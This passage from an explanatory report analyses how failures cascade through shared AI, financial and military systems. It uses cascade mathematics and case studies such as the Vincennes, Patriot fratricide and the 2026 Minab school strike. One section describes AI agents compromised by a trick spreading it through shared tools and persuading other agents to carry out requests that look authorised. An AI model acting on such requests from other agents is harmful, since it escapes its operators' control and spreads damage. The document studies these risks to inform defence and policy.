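Suppose that 100 banks each run their own payment system, which fails on one day in a hundred, and that a shared system would fail on only one day in a thousand. Switching to the shared system would give each bank a tenth as many days of failure, but all 100 banks would stop together about once every three years. If they kept separate systems that failed independently, an average of one bank would be down each day, and ten or more would be down on the same day about once in 36,000 years.

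Whether sharing one AI is better than using different ones depends on how fast the damage grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If one bank is down, its customers can borrow money or use a card from another bank, and shops lose few sales. If all 100 are down, customers have neither option. For email in a quiet week, ten times fewer failures may well be worth an occasional failure that affects everyone, but that tradeoff is harder to accept for payments or missile defence.

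Correlated errors strengthen the reply in one respect, because having many separate systems helps less if they tend to err together. Based on figures from Ross and colleagues, a single system would be more accurate than the average of a hundred existing models if its variance were about half that of one model today. If the models' errors were independent, its variance would have to be a hundred times lower than one model's. The simulated market also supports the reply, since identical agents improved prices as long as their information was sound. However, variance describes errors of ordinary size and is a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be.

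The reply also assumes that testing covers the conditions the system will meet. Microsoft introduced the defect in July as part of a fix, which ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines, while it was worse on newer ones with more processor cores, according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. Still, one outage doesn't refute the case for a shared service, because the same organisations might have lost more hours of email over the years if each had run its own servers.

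The Bank of England said in November that the Microsoft and Google outages showed why financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Later sections consider how well using several suppliers works, but a firm first has to know what its suppliers have in common. After the Google outage, Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA UK asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one, ITPro reports. AI adds more layers to check, because many companies adapt models from the big cloud providers and sell the result under their own names. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the firm at the end of such a chain may not know about weaknesses that a company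 further up has already found.

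## How a failure spreads and why speed matters

In Microsoft's email outage of 12 November 2026, the gateway servers shared a defect but failed one after another, as traffic moved from those that had stopped to those still running. This is contagion, and it can also reach parts that have no defect. For example, a bank whose software works well can fail because another bank can't repay a loan.

### How large a cascade gets

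Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One failure then causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, T, counts the original failure and everything that follows from it:

T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Everything after the first 1 equals R times the whole sum, so T = 1 + R·T. Solving for T gives:

T = 1/(1 − R), as long as R is below 1

If each failure directly causes an average of R others, one failure leads to an average total of 5 failures, including the first, at R = 0.8, 20 at R = 0.95 and 100 at R = 0.99. When R is close to 1, a small change in it makes a large difference that is hard to see in advance. Twenty failures would directly cause about 16 others at R = 0.8 and 19 at R = 0.95, but the average cascade is four times as large at R = 0.95. These are averages, so most failures may cause no others while a few set off long chains.

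At R = 1 or more, the sum has no limit and a large cascade becomes possible, though not certain. A standard result for large random networks, which Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply to AI agents, gives the share S of the network that a large cascade reaches:

S = 1 − e^(−R·S)

A part escapes a large cascade only if no failed part passes the failure on to it. On average R·S failed parts would do so, and the chance that none does is e^(−R·S). S, the share of the network that a large cascade reaches, is also the chance that a failure in a random place starts one. S is 9% at R = 1.05, about 31% at R = 1.2 and about 80% at R = 2. A system that has just crossed the threshold may therefore survive many failures before one spreads widely.

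### When more links help and when they hurt

The formulas above give each failed part a separate chance of bringing down a neighbour, but many firms can survive losing one customer or lender and not several. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each part of a network a threshold, the share of its neighbours that must change before it changes too. A firm with a threshold of 20% fails if one of its five partners fails, but survives if one of six does. Watts calls a part "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can tip it. A small failure can grow into a very large cascade only if enough vulnerable parts are connected to each other across the network.

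Watts simulated random networks of 10,000 parts and made one part fail in each. Large cascades occurred only in a middle range of connectivity, because with very few links a failure had no path through the network, and with very many, one failed neighbour was too small a share of a part's neighbours to make it fail too. Near the upper end of the range, nearly all cascades stayed tiny but a rare one became enormous, with little in between. A regulator watching such a network would see it absorb one shock after another, with no moderate cascade as a warning.

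Watts also found that networks with more varied thresholds were more vulnerable, presumably because some parts then have very low thresholds. So although using different AI models can make errors less alike, a mixture of trading agents that are quick to sell and ones that are slow to sell might spread a panic more easily than a uniformly moderate group.

When banks owe each other money, the effect of extra links between them depends on the size of the shock. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that must pay depositors, workers and tax authorities before they repay each other. A bank that runs short sells its investments early at a loss. If that doesn't raise enough, it defaults, and its creditors may default as well.

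Suppose a bank defaults on £75 million, and ten other banks can each lose £10 million and survive. If it owed them equal amounts, each loses £7.5 million and none fails. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes money to only one other, the first creditor absorbs £10 million, fails, and leaves the next bank with a £65 million loss. That bank also absorbs £10 million and passes on the rest, and seven banks fail before the loss is small enough to absorb. Dense links are better here. But if the original default is £150 million, sharing it equally costs each bank £15 million and all ten fail. If the banks had been in two groups of five with almost no loans between them, only one group would have failed.

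This simplified example follows the main result of Acemoglu and colleagues. Dense links protect banks against small shocks by spreading the loss, but once shocks pass a certain size or number, the same links spread failure. Groups of banks with only weak links between them then do better, but more of the loss falls on the depositors, workers and others whom the failed banks owe. Common-cause failure makes the problem worse, because a faulty shared model could hit many banks at once, causing the kind of large shock that dense links spread.

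This result does not hold for every kind of link. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that when firms pass on shocks in proportion, as in some supply-chain models, the number of links matters less than how unevenly they are distributed. An economy in which every firm buys from one supplier is then more exposed than one with the same number of links spread evenly.

### Networks that depend on each other

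A power station needs a communication network to control it, and that network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models pairs of networks like these, where each part of one network depends on exactly one part of the other. The researchers removed some power stations at random, which stopped the communication nodes that depended on them. Any piece cut off from the main body of its own network also stopped, along with its partners in the other network. This could cut off further pieces, and the failures went back and forth until no more pieces broke away.

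If each part has four links on average, a single random network keeps a large working core until about 75% of its parts are gone, but the linked pair collapses after the loss of about 39%. The collapse is abrupt, with about 31% of the parts still working just before that point and almost none just beyond it. Hubs, the parts with many links, make a single network more resistant to random failures but weaken a linked pair, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected part of the other.

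In a 2009 draft, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how many rounds of failure a collapse takes and found that the number is largest near the tipping point. A system pushed only slightly past that point might therefore fail slowly enough for people to intervene, although the slow start could also persuade them that nothing serious was wrong.

Their real example is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, when power station shutdowns disabled communication nodes, which caused more stations to fail. The researchers mapped the two real networks but assumed that each internet server depended on the nearest power station, so the map illustrates the mechanism rather than reconstructing the blackout. The model also leaves out batteries and backup generators, which would make a real system sturdier. An AI service that helped run a power grid and drew its electricity from that grid would create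 the same kind of loop.

### AI agents that set each other off

In a monograph that gives only their own views, Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board treat harmful actions by AI agents as a self-exciting process. In such a process, each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. For example, a trick that fools one agent might reach others through a tool they share.

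If b harmful events a day start spontaneously and each event directly triggers η others on average, the long-run daily rate is b/(1 − η). This is the cascade formula with η in place of R. With two spontaneous events a day, the long-run rate is 4 events a day at η = 0.5 and 20 at η = 0.9. An investigator who saw 20 incidents a day might look for 20 causes, when 18 of the incidents were consequences of the other two. At η = 1 or more, the rate never settles and the number of events can grow without limit.

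Nagaraj and Lee show that splitting the agents into m isolated groups divides η by m. A population with η = 1.5 would become stable if its owners split it in two, because each half would have η = 0.75. This assumes that agents do not replace lost links with new ones inside their own group. In the monograph's separate network model, the ratio inside each group stays the same, so splitting limits how far an outbreak can spread but doesn't prevent one.

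Cutting technical links may not be enough, because agents can also persuade each other. A compromised agent might send a request that looks authorised, and the recipient would carry it out using its own permissions. In the monograph's example, each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and persuades 0.4 more. Neither route could sustain a large cascade alone, but together they produce 1.2 new compromised agents for each existing one, which could. Adding the two numbers is only correct if a persuaded agent can also spread the technical attack. If it can pass on only persuasion, the outbreak dies out, because its growth depends on the larger number, 0.8, which is below 1.

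The monograph also shows that agents built on entirely different models could fail together if they copied each other more under stress. No experiment has tested whether stress has this effect. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that gives some reason to doubt that agents copy each other much, at least in calm conditions. AI agents followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals in the original human experiment. But agents instructed to maximise profit began to copy others when it was profitable, so the risk of copying may depend largely on how a firm sets up its agents.

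These results are all theoretical. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics, and their simulations test whether the formulas are internally consistent, not whether they describe real agents. Nobody has measured η for the agents that banks or armed forces use. It would be hardest to measure at high values, where it matters most. Even in the simulations, estimates at η = 0.95 varied so much that the researchers left them out of their accuracy figures.

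### What a minute's delay costs

The cascade formula does not include time. At R = 0.8, the average cascade totals five failures whether it takes a second or a year. Speed matters because people can lower R during a cascade, for instance by cutting a link or lending a bank cash, but only if they act before it ends.

If failures double every 10 seconds, their number after t seconds is 2^(t/10) times the initial number. If people stop the spread after 60 seconds, there will be 64 times as many failures as at the start, and if they take 120 seconds, there will be 4,096 times as many. Slowing the machines so that failures double every 20 seconds helps as much as halving the time people take to respond, because there would then be only 64 times the initial number after 120 seconds.

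If failures doubled every 10 seconds, a single failure among 1,000 firms would spread to all of them in about 100 seconds, though in practice growth would slow before then as fewer healthy firms remained. Once every firm had failed, a response after two minutes would save no more firms than a response after two hours. OpenAI's engineers took about 51 minutes to withdraw a faulty update in July 2026, which is fast enough to limit an ordinary outage but too slow to contain failures that double every 10 seconds.

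The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the opinions of members from banks, technology companies and universities, not findings by the Bank. Members thought AI agents might shorten decision times enough to make kill switches and circuit breakers harder to use effectively. Some doubted that AI posed new risks compared with older algorithmic trading. They have a point, since conventional trading programs contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Members also noted that AI is less predictable and can operate at a different scale, which would make it harder to choose suitable limits in advance.

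Stopping a system quickly also doesn't help once it has taken an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee assume that human review cannot intercept such an action, and conclude that only measures taken beforehand reduce the risk. Their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, which fits a missile launch better than a bank transfer that staff can hold for checking.

### From a mistaken strike to falling markets

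A cascade could also spread from defence into the economy. Suppose an automated defence system on a warship misidentifies a foreign patrol aircraft and shoots it down. The other government believes the attack was deliberate and closes a nearby strait. Shipping companies keep their tankers away, the oil price jumps, and trading agents at many funds sell shares. The falling share prices cause other agents to sell.

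The middle of this chain happened in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iranian forces warned ships by radio not to enter the Strait of Hormuz, and some tankers began avoiding it, according to CNA's *US-Israel strikes on Iran put focus on the Strait of Hormuz*. Shah's *Strait of Hormuz 2026* (2026) reports that tanker traffic fell by 70% within 24 hours and that insurers had withdrawn an essential type of cover by 5 March. Crude exports from the Gulf fell from 18.8 million barrels a day in January to 3.4 million in June, and Brent crude briefly passed $100 a barrel in July, according to Khaleej Times' *Oil markets brace for prolonged squeeze as Hormuz blockage deepens* (2026).

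| Link in the chain | Precedent or assumption |
|---|---|
| An automated defence system attacks the wrong target | Precedents for mistaken attacks, but not for one that started this chain |
| The other government closes the strait in response | Assumed: Iran was responding to deliberate attacks |
| Ships stay away | Precedent in 2026 |
| The oil price rises | Precedent in 2026 |
| Trading agents sell and set off more selling | Assumed: automated selling has precedents, but not as part of this chain |

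The whole chain is less likely than any one of its links. Suppose that after a mistaken strike there is a one-in-five chance that the other government closes the strait, a nine-in-ten chance that ships then stay away, a nine-in-ten chance that the oil price then jumps, and a one-in-five chance that this sets off a wave of automated selling. Multiplying these invented figures gives about a 3% chance of the whole chain. Halving any one of them would halve the overall chance, so a country could reduce the risk without knowing which link was weakest.

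The easiest time to intervene is probably between the strike and the closure, because governments usually act more slowly than machines. The government that fired could admit the mistake, offer compensation and let the other side inspect the evidence. It might have only hours to do this, and the other government would have to believe it.

Markets may move before the earlier steps in the chain happen. Oil reached a seven-month high in February, before the attack on Iran, because traders expected one. MarineLink's *Oil Rises $2 as Iran Announces Closure of Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that in June Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed after further American strikes, while the US military said ships were still passing through. Brent rose $2.30 to $95.40 amid these conflicting reports. Trading agents that reacted to the first headline could start selling before it was clear whether the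 strait was closed.

Other routes and spare supplies reduce how much a closed strait raises the oil price. Saudi Arabia sent oil through a pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu, but by July attacks on shipping there threatened that route too. American stocks of crude fell by 79 million barrels between the start of the war and early June. JP Morgan estimated that world supply had fallen by 11.1 million barrels a day and demand by 5.1 million, Khaleej Times reported. Lower demand held the price down, but part of the drop in demand came from weaker petrochemical activity, which is itself economic damage.

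The last link would break if enough investors with cash were willing to buy while the agents sold. Lenders could help by not demanding immediate repayment from funds that had lost money, since those funds would otherwise have to sell more. A pause in trading would give everyone time to check the news, but oil would stay scarce until the ships sailed again.

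## How an automated defence system attacks the wrong target

When a warship shoots down the wrong aircraft, the error has usually occurred before the weapon fires. An automated engagement has five steps: sensors detect an object, software classifies it, the system ranks it against other threats, a person or a preset rule authorises firing, and a weapon fires. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an early error can make a harmless object look like a well-established threat by the time an officer sees it.

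### From detection to firing

Suppose an anti-ship missile flies just above the waves at 300 metres a second and comes over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away. It will hit in about 83 seconds. If the radar takes 10 seconds to confirm that the object is real, and the interceptor must launch at least 30 seconds before impact, the crew has about 43 seconds to decide. The crew may have several minutes to decide about an aircraft at high altitude, because radar can detect it from much farther away.

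Radar sometimes picks up birds, waves or decoys, and hills or jamming can hide real aircraft from it. If there is time, the crew can look for the object on a second sensor or ask a nearby ship's crew what their radar shows.

Software classifies the object by comparing its speed, height, course and radar reflection with those of known aircraft and missiles. It also sends a coded radio query that friendly military aircraft answer automatically, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken. A person can also call the aircraft by radio, consult a list of airline flights or check whether the aircraft is climbing, but probably can't do all three in 43 seconds.

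Classifying objects on the ground is also difficult. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the same outlet that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

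An air-defence system usually ranks threats by how soon they could hit, so an airliner that the software has labelled a fighter will move up the list as it comes closer. The most useful check is whether the aircraft is behaving like a fighter. Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank ground targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike, Military Times reports. A mislabelled target could therefore already be ranked highly and have a written legal justification when an officer first sees it.

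In manual mode, the weapon fires only if someone approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone intervenes, so a confused officer who does nothing lets the attack go ahead. Human review adds little safety in either mode if the officer's only information is the system's own label for the target. After launch, the crew can at best order the missile to destroy itself, and only if it can receive the order.

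On 22 December 2024, errors at nearly every step led the American cruiser Gettysburg to shoot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings of the Navy's investigation. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was failing, and the sailors on watch did not know. They mistook a jet about to land on an American aircraft carrier for an anti-ship missile, and the captain decided to fire. Sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The two airmen ejected safely, and a second missile missed another F/A-18 by one or two plane lengths. The investigators held the captain responsible despite the faulty equipment, because he could have understood its problems and allowed for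 them.

### Why most alarms can be false

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong most of the times it gives an alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over ten million days there would be about 100 attacks, nearly all of which the system would detect. On the remaining days it would give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the 1,100 alarms would be real, or 9%. As a formula:

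P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

The numerator is the chance of an attack that the system detects, and the denominator adds the chance of a false alarm. Perfect detection would barely change the probability that an alarm signals a real attack, but cutting false alarms to 1 day in 100,000 would raise it to about 50%.

The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was in the first place:

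| Chance of an attack on a given day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

Officers should therefore doubt the alarm in peacetime but usually believe it in the middle of a war. The alarm is harder to judge in a crisis, because nobody knows which row of the table applies. That depends on what the other government intends, which radar can't detect.

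A second sensor with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In the peacetime case, two simultaneous alarms would then mean a real attack 99.9% of the time. But if the second sensor also gave a false alarm half the times the first one did, the figure would be about 17%. Google's two generator controllers in London had the most extreme form of this problem of shared errors, because they read the same sensors.

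### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor. The crew thought it was descending at the speed of a fighter, and Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired. All 290 people on board died.

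The ship's Aegis system had measured the flight correctly. The crew misinterpreted the system's data on altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The system's main fault was that its displays made operators compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and to test whether operators were psychologically ready for combat.

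Procedures also failed. A sailor checked a list of civilian flights but missed Flight 655, which had left late. The ship's radio warnings did not make clear to the pilots which aircraft they were meant for. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought stress had contributed to the operators' mistakes.

Carlucci approved the findings and withdrew a proposed censure in his memorandum at the front of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Nobody was disciplined. The armed forces were investigating themselves, so their conclusion that nobody had been negligent calls for caution. The Navy also had an interest in finding that an expensive new system had worked, but the ship's recorded data supports that finding.

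### Patriot and automation bias

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the automated system received more of the blame for targeting errors. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members. Two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not fire, and about a week after that a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, as SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* recounts.

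The software had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. The air-defence crew had about a minute to decide and no link to headquarters. They acted as they had been trained, but the training had concentrated on recognising threats and had hardly covered false alarms.

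American reviews found wider failures of procedure. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing which acknowledged that Patriot had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises, and which advised crews to run the system manually. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. It also found that Patriot ran largely on automatic and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software" (quoted in MIT Technology Review). That design would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles.

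The losses are a real example of the problem of rare events. The US Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, which implies about 11 engagements, two of them mistaken. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one flight in 20,000. The rate among flights that came within its range was higher, but still small. Nearly one engagement in five was a mistake, despite the small error rate per flight, because friendly flights were so common and enemy missiles so rare.

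Automation bias can lead operators to accept a machine's judgement when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a danger because the machine has not warned them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a 1999 experiment using a simulated flying task. People with a usually reliable automated aid did worse than people without one. The aided group missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice when perfectly accurate instruments contradicted it.

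Trusting a reliable machine is often sensible. If a system has been right 999 times, it will probably be right the next time, and an officer who overrides it on a hunch may let a real missile through. But an officer who always accepts its output will never catch its errors. Giving crews a second source of information and enough time to use it probably helps more than warning them about the bias.

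### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had a second source and some time to check the report, though not much of either, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

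The warning system was clearly at fault, and the procedure left little opportunity to correct the error. Petrov's job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. In effect, he estimated how likely an attack was before deciding how much to believe the alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch.

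Petrov's judgement was right, but his reasons were not conclusive. A strike aimed at the Soviet leadership might have begun with a few missiles, and ground radar could not have detected them until later in their flight. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, so the account comes largely from interviews that he and a former commander gave after the Cold War. His superiors might also have rejected the warning if he had reported it as genuine, so it is uncertain whether he alone prevented a war.

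### Iran and Ukraine in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database therefore still listed the site as military.

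Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg News that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had previously taken hours, and that no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If so, they showed automation bias by treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was valid.

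Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added tools that look for such inconsistencies. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had earlier blamed people and old data. No report shows that AI chose the school by itself, and the outdated record could have misled a team without any AI. But a slower process would have given someone more time to compare old and new satellite photographs. The Pentagon had not released its report by October, so evidence about AI's share of the blame is still second-hand.

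American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention. Still, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials think the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while people may have been unable to keep up. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet) cites a CNN report that a chatbot's misreading of a ship's cargo also nearly led American forces to board a Chinese vessel that spring. Officials found the error after military aircraft had taken off.

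The war's known friendly-fire losses add little to the evidence about automation, because the reports on them do not identify it as a factor. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that investigators suspect a Kuwaiti fighter shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March. The Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December.

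In Ukraine, by contrast, software seems to have made the final choice of target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on the findings of Ukrainian investigators. Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to find its own target, probably propane tanks. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group that included the fatal drone was sending no radio signals. The investigators also found Nvidia minicomputers that held images of the terrain, and code showing which kinds of object the software would attack. The newspaper photographed the computers from two drones but did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone, so the evidence about that drone depends on the Ukrainian account.

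The drone missed its target because it failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software mistook people for tanks, and the Russian operators had already sent the drone to a civilian site. The case is therefore poor evidence of misidentification by AI. It better supports the claim that armed forces have begun to use weapons that choose their own targets and can't be called back, since a drone without an antenna can't receive an order to stop.

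### Tired crews and copied faults

Defenders of automation argue that tired or frightened people make more mistakes than machines do. The Vincennes incident supports this argument, since a program that used the ship's own measurements would have registered that the airliner was climbing. If machines make fewer mistaken attacks, requiring a person to approve each shot could lead to more deaths. But a fair comparison needs records of how often people and machines err in similar conditions, and armed forces rarely publish them. Patriot's record in Iraq is a reason not to assume that machines make fewer mistakes.

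Even if automated systems make fewer errors, many may happen at once, like the failures of banks that share a payment system. A fleet whose ships share a software fault might go ten years without a mistaken attack and then make ten in one day, when an unusual radar signal or a new type of aircraft triggers the fault on many of them.

After the Gettysburg incident, the US Navy found that the ship's IFF software problem existed "across the board", according to a Navy officer quoted by The War Zone. More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in sustained combat, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. On the Gettysburg, the fault had combined with poor training and other broken equipment, which may be why it did not cause similar losses elsewhere.

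Shared software is easier to repair, because one correction can fix a fault on every ship. But until the Navy corrects the fault, an enemy who learns how to trigger it could do so on many ships at once. A government that lost ten aircraft to another country's ships in one day would also find it hard to believe the attacks were accidental.

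## How automated forces could escalate a conflict nobody wanted

A mistaken attack doesn't start a war unless the other side responds and the exchange grows. If both sides have automated their forces, the exchange could grow before either government understands what began it.

### When each side answers the other

Suppose each side answers the last attack with one r times as strong. The tenth response is then r¹⁰ times as strong as the first attack, which is about 6.2 times as strong if r = 1.2 and about 0.11 times as strong if r = 0.8.

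The ratio of each attack to the one it answers, r, can exceed 1 even if neither side wants escalation. If both sides intend only to match the last attack, but each overestimates it by a fifth, r is 1.2. If instead one side answers with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of responses multiplies the violence by 0.9, and the fighting dies down. One restrained side can therefore end an exchange, but only if it is restrained enough. If it answered with 0.7 times the force, each pair would multiply the violence by 1.05, and the fighting would escalate.

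The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races in a similar way in the 1930s. With x and y as the two sides' stocks of arms, his equations for how fast the stocks grow are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much cost and fatigue hold it back. The grievances g and h would make each side arm even if the other had no weapons. When x stops changing, the first equation gives x = (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit of arms on the other side adds k/a units to x. Likewise, each extra unit of x adds l/b units to y. Like r, these two ratios determine the outcome. The race settles down if their product is below 1 and runs away if it is above 1.

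Cost and fatigue restrain an arms race over years, as taxpayers object to the bill. They would hardly affect an exchange of fire that lasted minutes, so restraint would have to come from the software's rules or from people intervening. Ten responses that take six hours each last two and a half days, which gives governments time to talk in between, but ten that take 30 seconds each are over in five minutes. Nobody has measured r for real automated forces, so the model shows what escalation would require but not how likely it is.

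### What "flash war" means

Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security think tank, uses the phrase "flash war" for a conflict in which machines respond to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. The phrase comes from stock market flash crashes like the one in 2010. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that can halt trading on stock markets. In a December 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he still posed flash war as a question rather than a forecast.

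In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton develop the comparison with the 2010 flash crash. They expect a military AI system to escalate because its goal is to win. Each step may improve its side's chances in the battle but make a wider war more likely, much as selling in a falling market protects one investor but pushes the price down for everyone. Human investors also sold during the crash and made it worse, so putting people back in charge would not necessarily calm a battle. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but a commander can stop only one side's forces and may lose the battle by doing so.

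The comparison with markets is imperfect. A trading program can send thousands of orders at almost no cost, but an army has only so many drones and missiles within range of the enemy. This limits a local exchange of fire unless someone brings in more weapons. However, a government can't reverse a missile strike, whereas share prices recovered within minutes in 2010.

### How a clash could grow into a war

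A government could take another country's mistake for a deliberate attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how this could happen when both sides use AI to interpret events. A fault in one country's software produces an odd movement or a shot, and the other country's software classifies it as hostile. The first government may not know why its system did this, so it can't quickly give a convincing explanation.

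Iran's leaders treated the American attack on Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as deliberate. According to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Ayatollah Khomeini called on Iranians to go to the front and fight the United States. The essay cites the case as evidence that mistaken attacks escalate conflicts, but the evidence is weak. Although the anger lasted for decades, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the attack.

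Fighting may also move faster than leaders can confer. Brown and colleagues imagine an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, and offers commanders several responses. With only minutes to choose, the commanders could not verify the report and might accept the system's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists warns that decisions would pass to smaller groups of people, and that a government that waited to check might look weak to its enemy. Formal human control may not help much. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) points out that algorithms already influence which targets and courses of action commanders see. A commander who is shown four options, all of them attacks, still makes the choice but may never consider making a phone call instead.

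Governments may let machines decide when to fire because their rivals have done so. If one side's drones fire within a second and the other side's wait 20 seconds for a person's approval, the slower side will lose many of its drones before they can shoot. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary quoted by Rodriguez, asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster but worse decisions. Once both sides have removed the delay, neither has gained an advantage, and both have less time to correct a mistake. Both would be safer if they both kept the delay, but each has a reason to drop it whatever the other does.

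Military and political leaders also have reasons to resist this pressure. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that military leaders want weapons that work reliably, and that political leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict grows. These reasons are strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for cheap drones, which an army can accept losing.

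### When nuclear forces seem at risk

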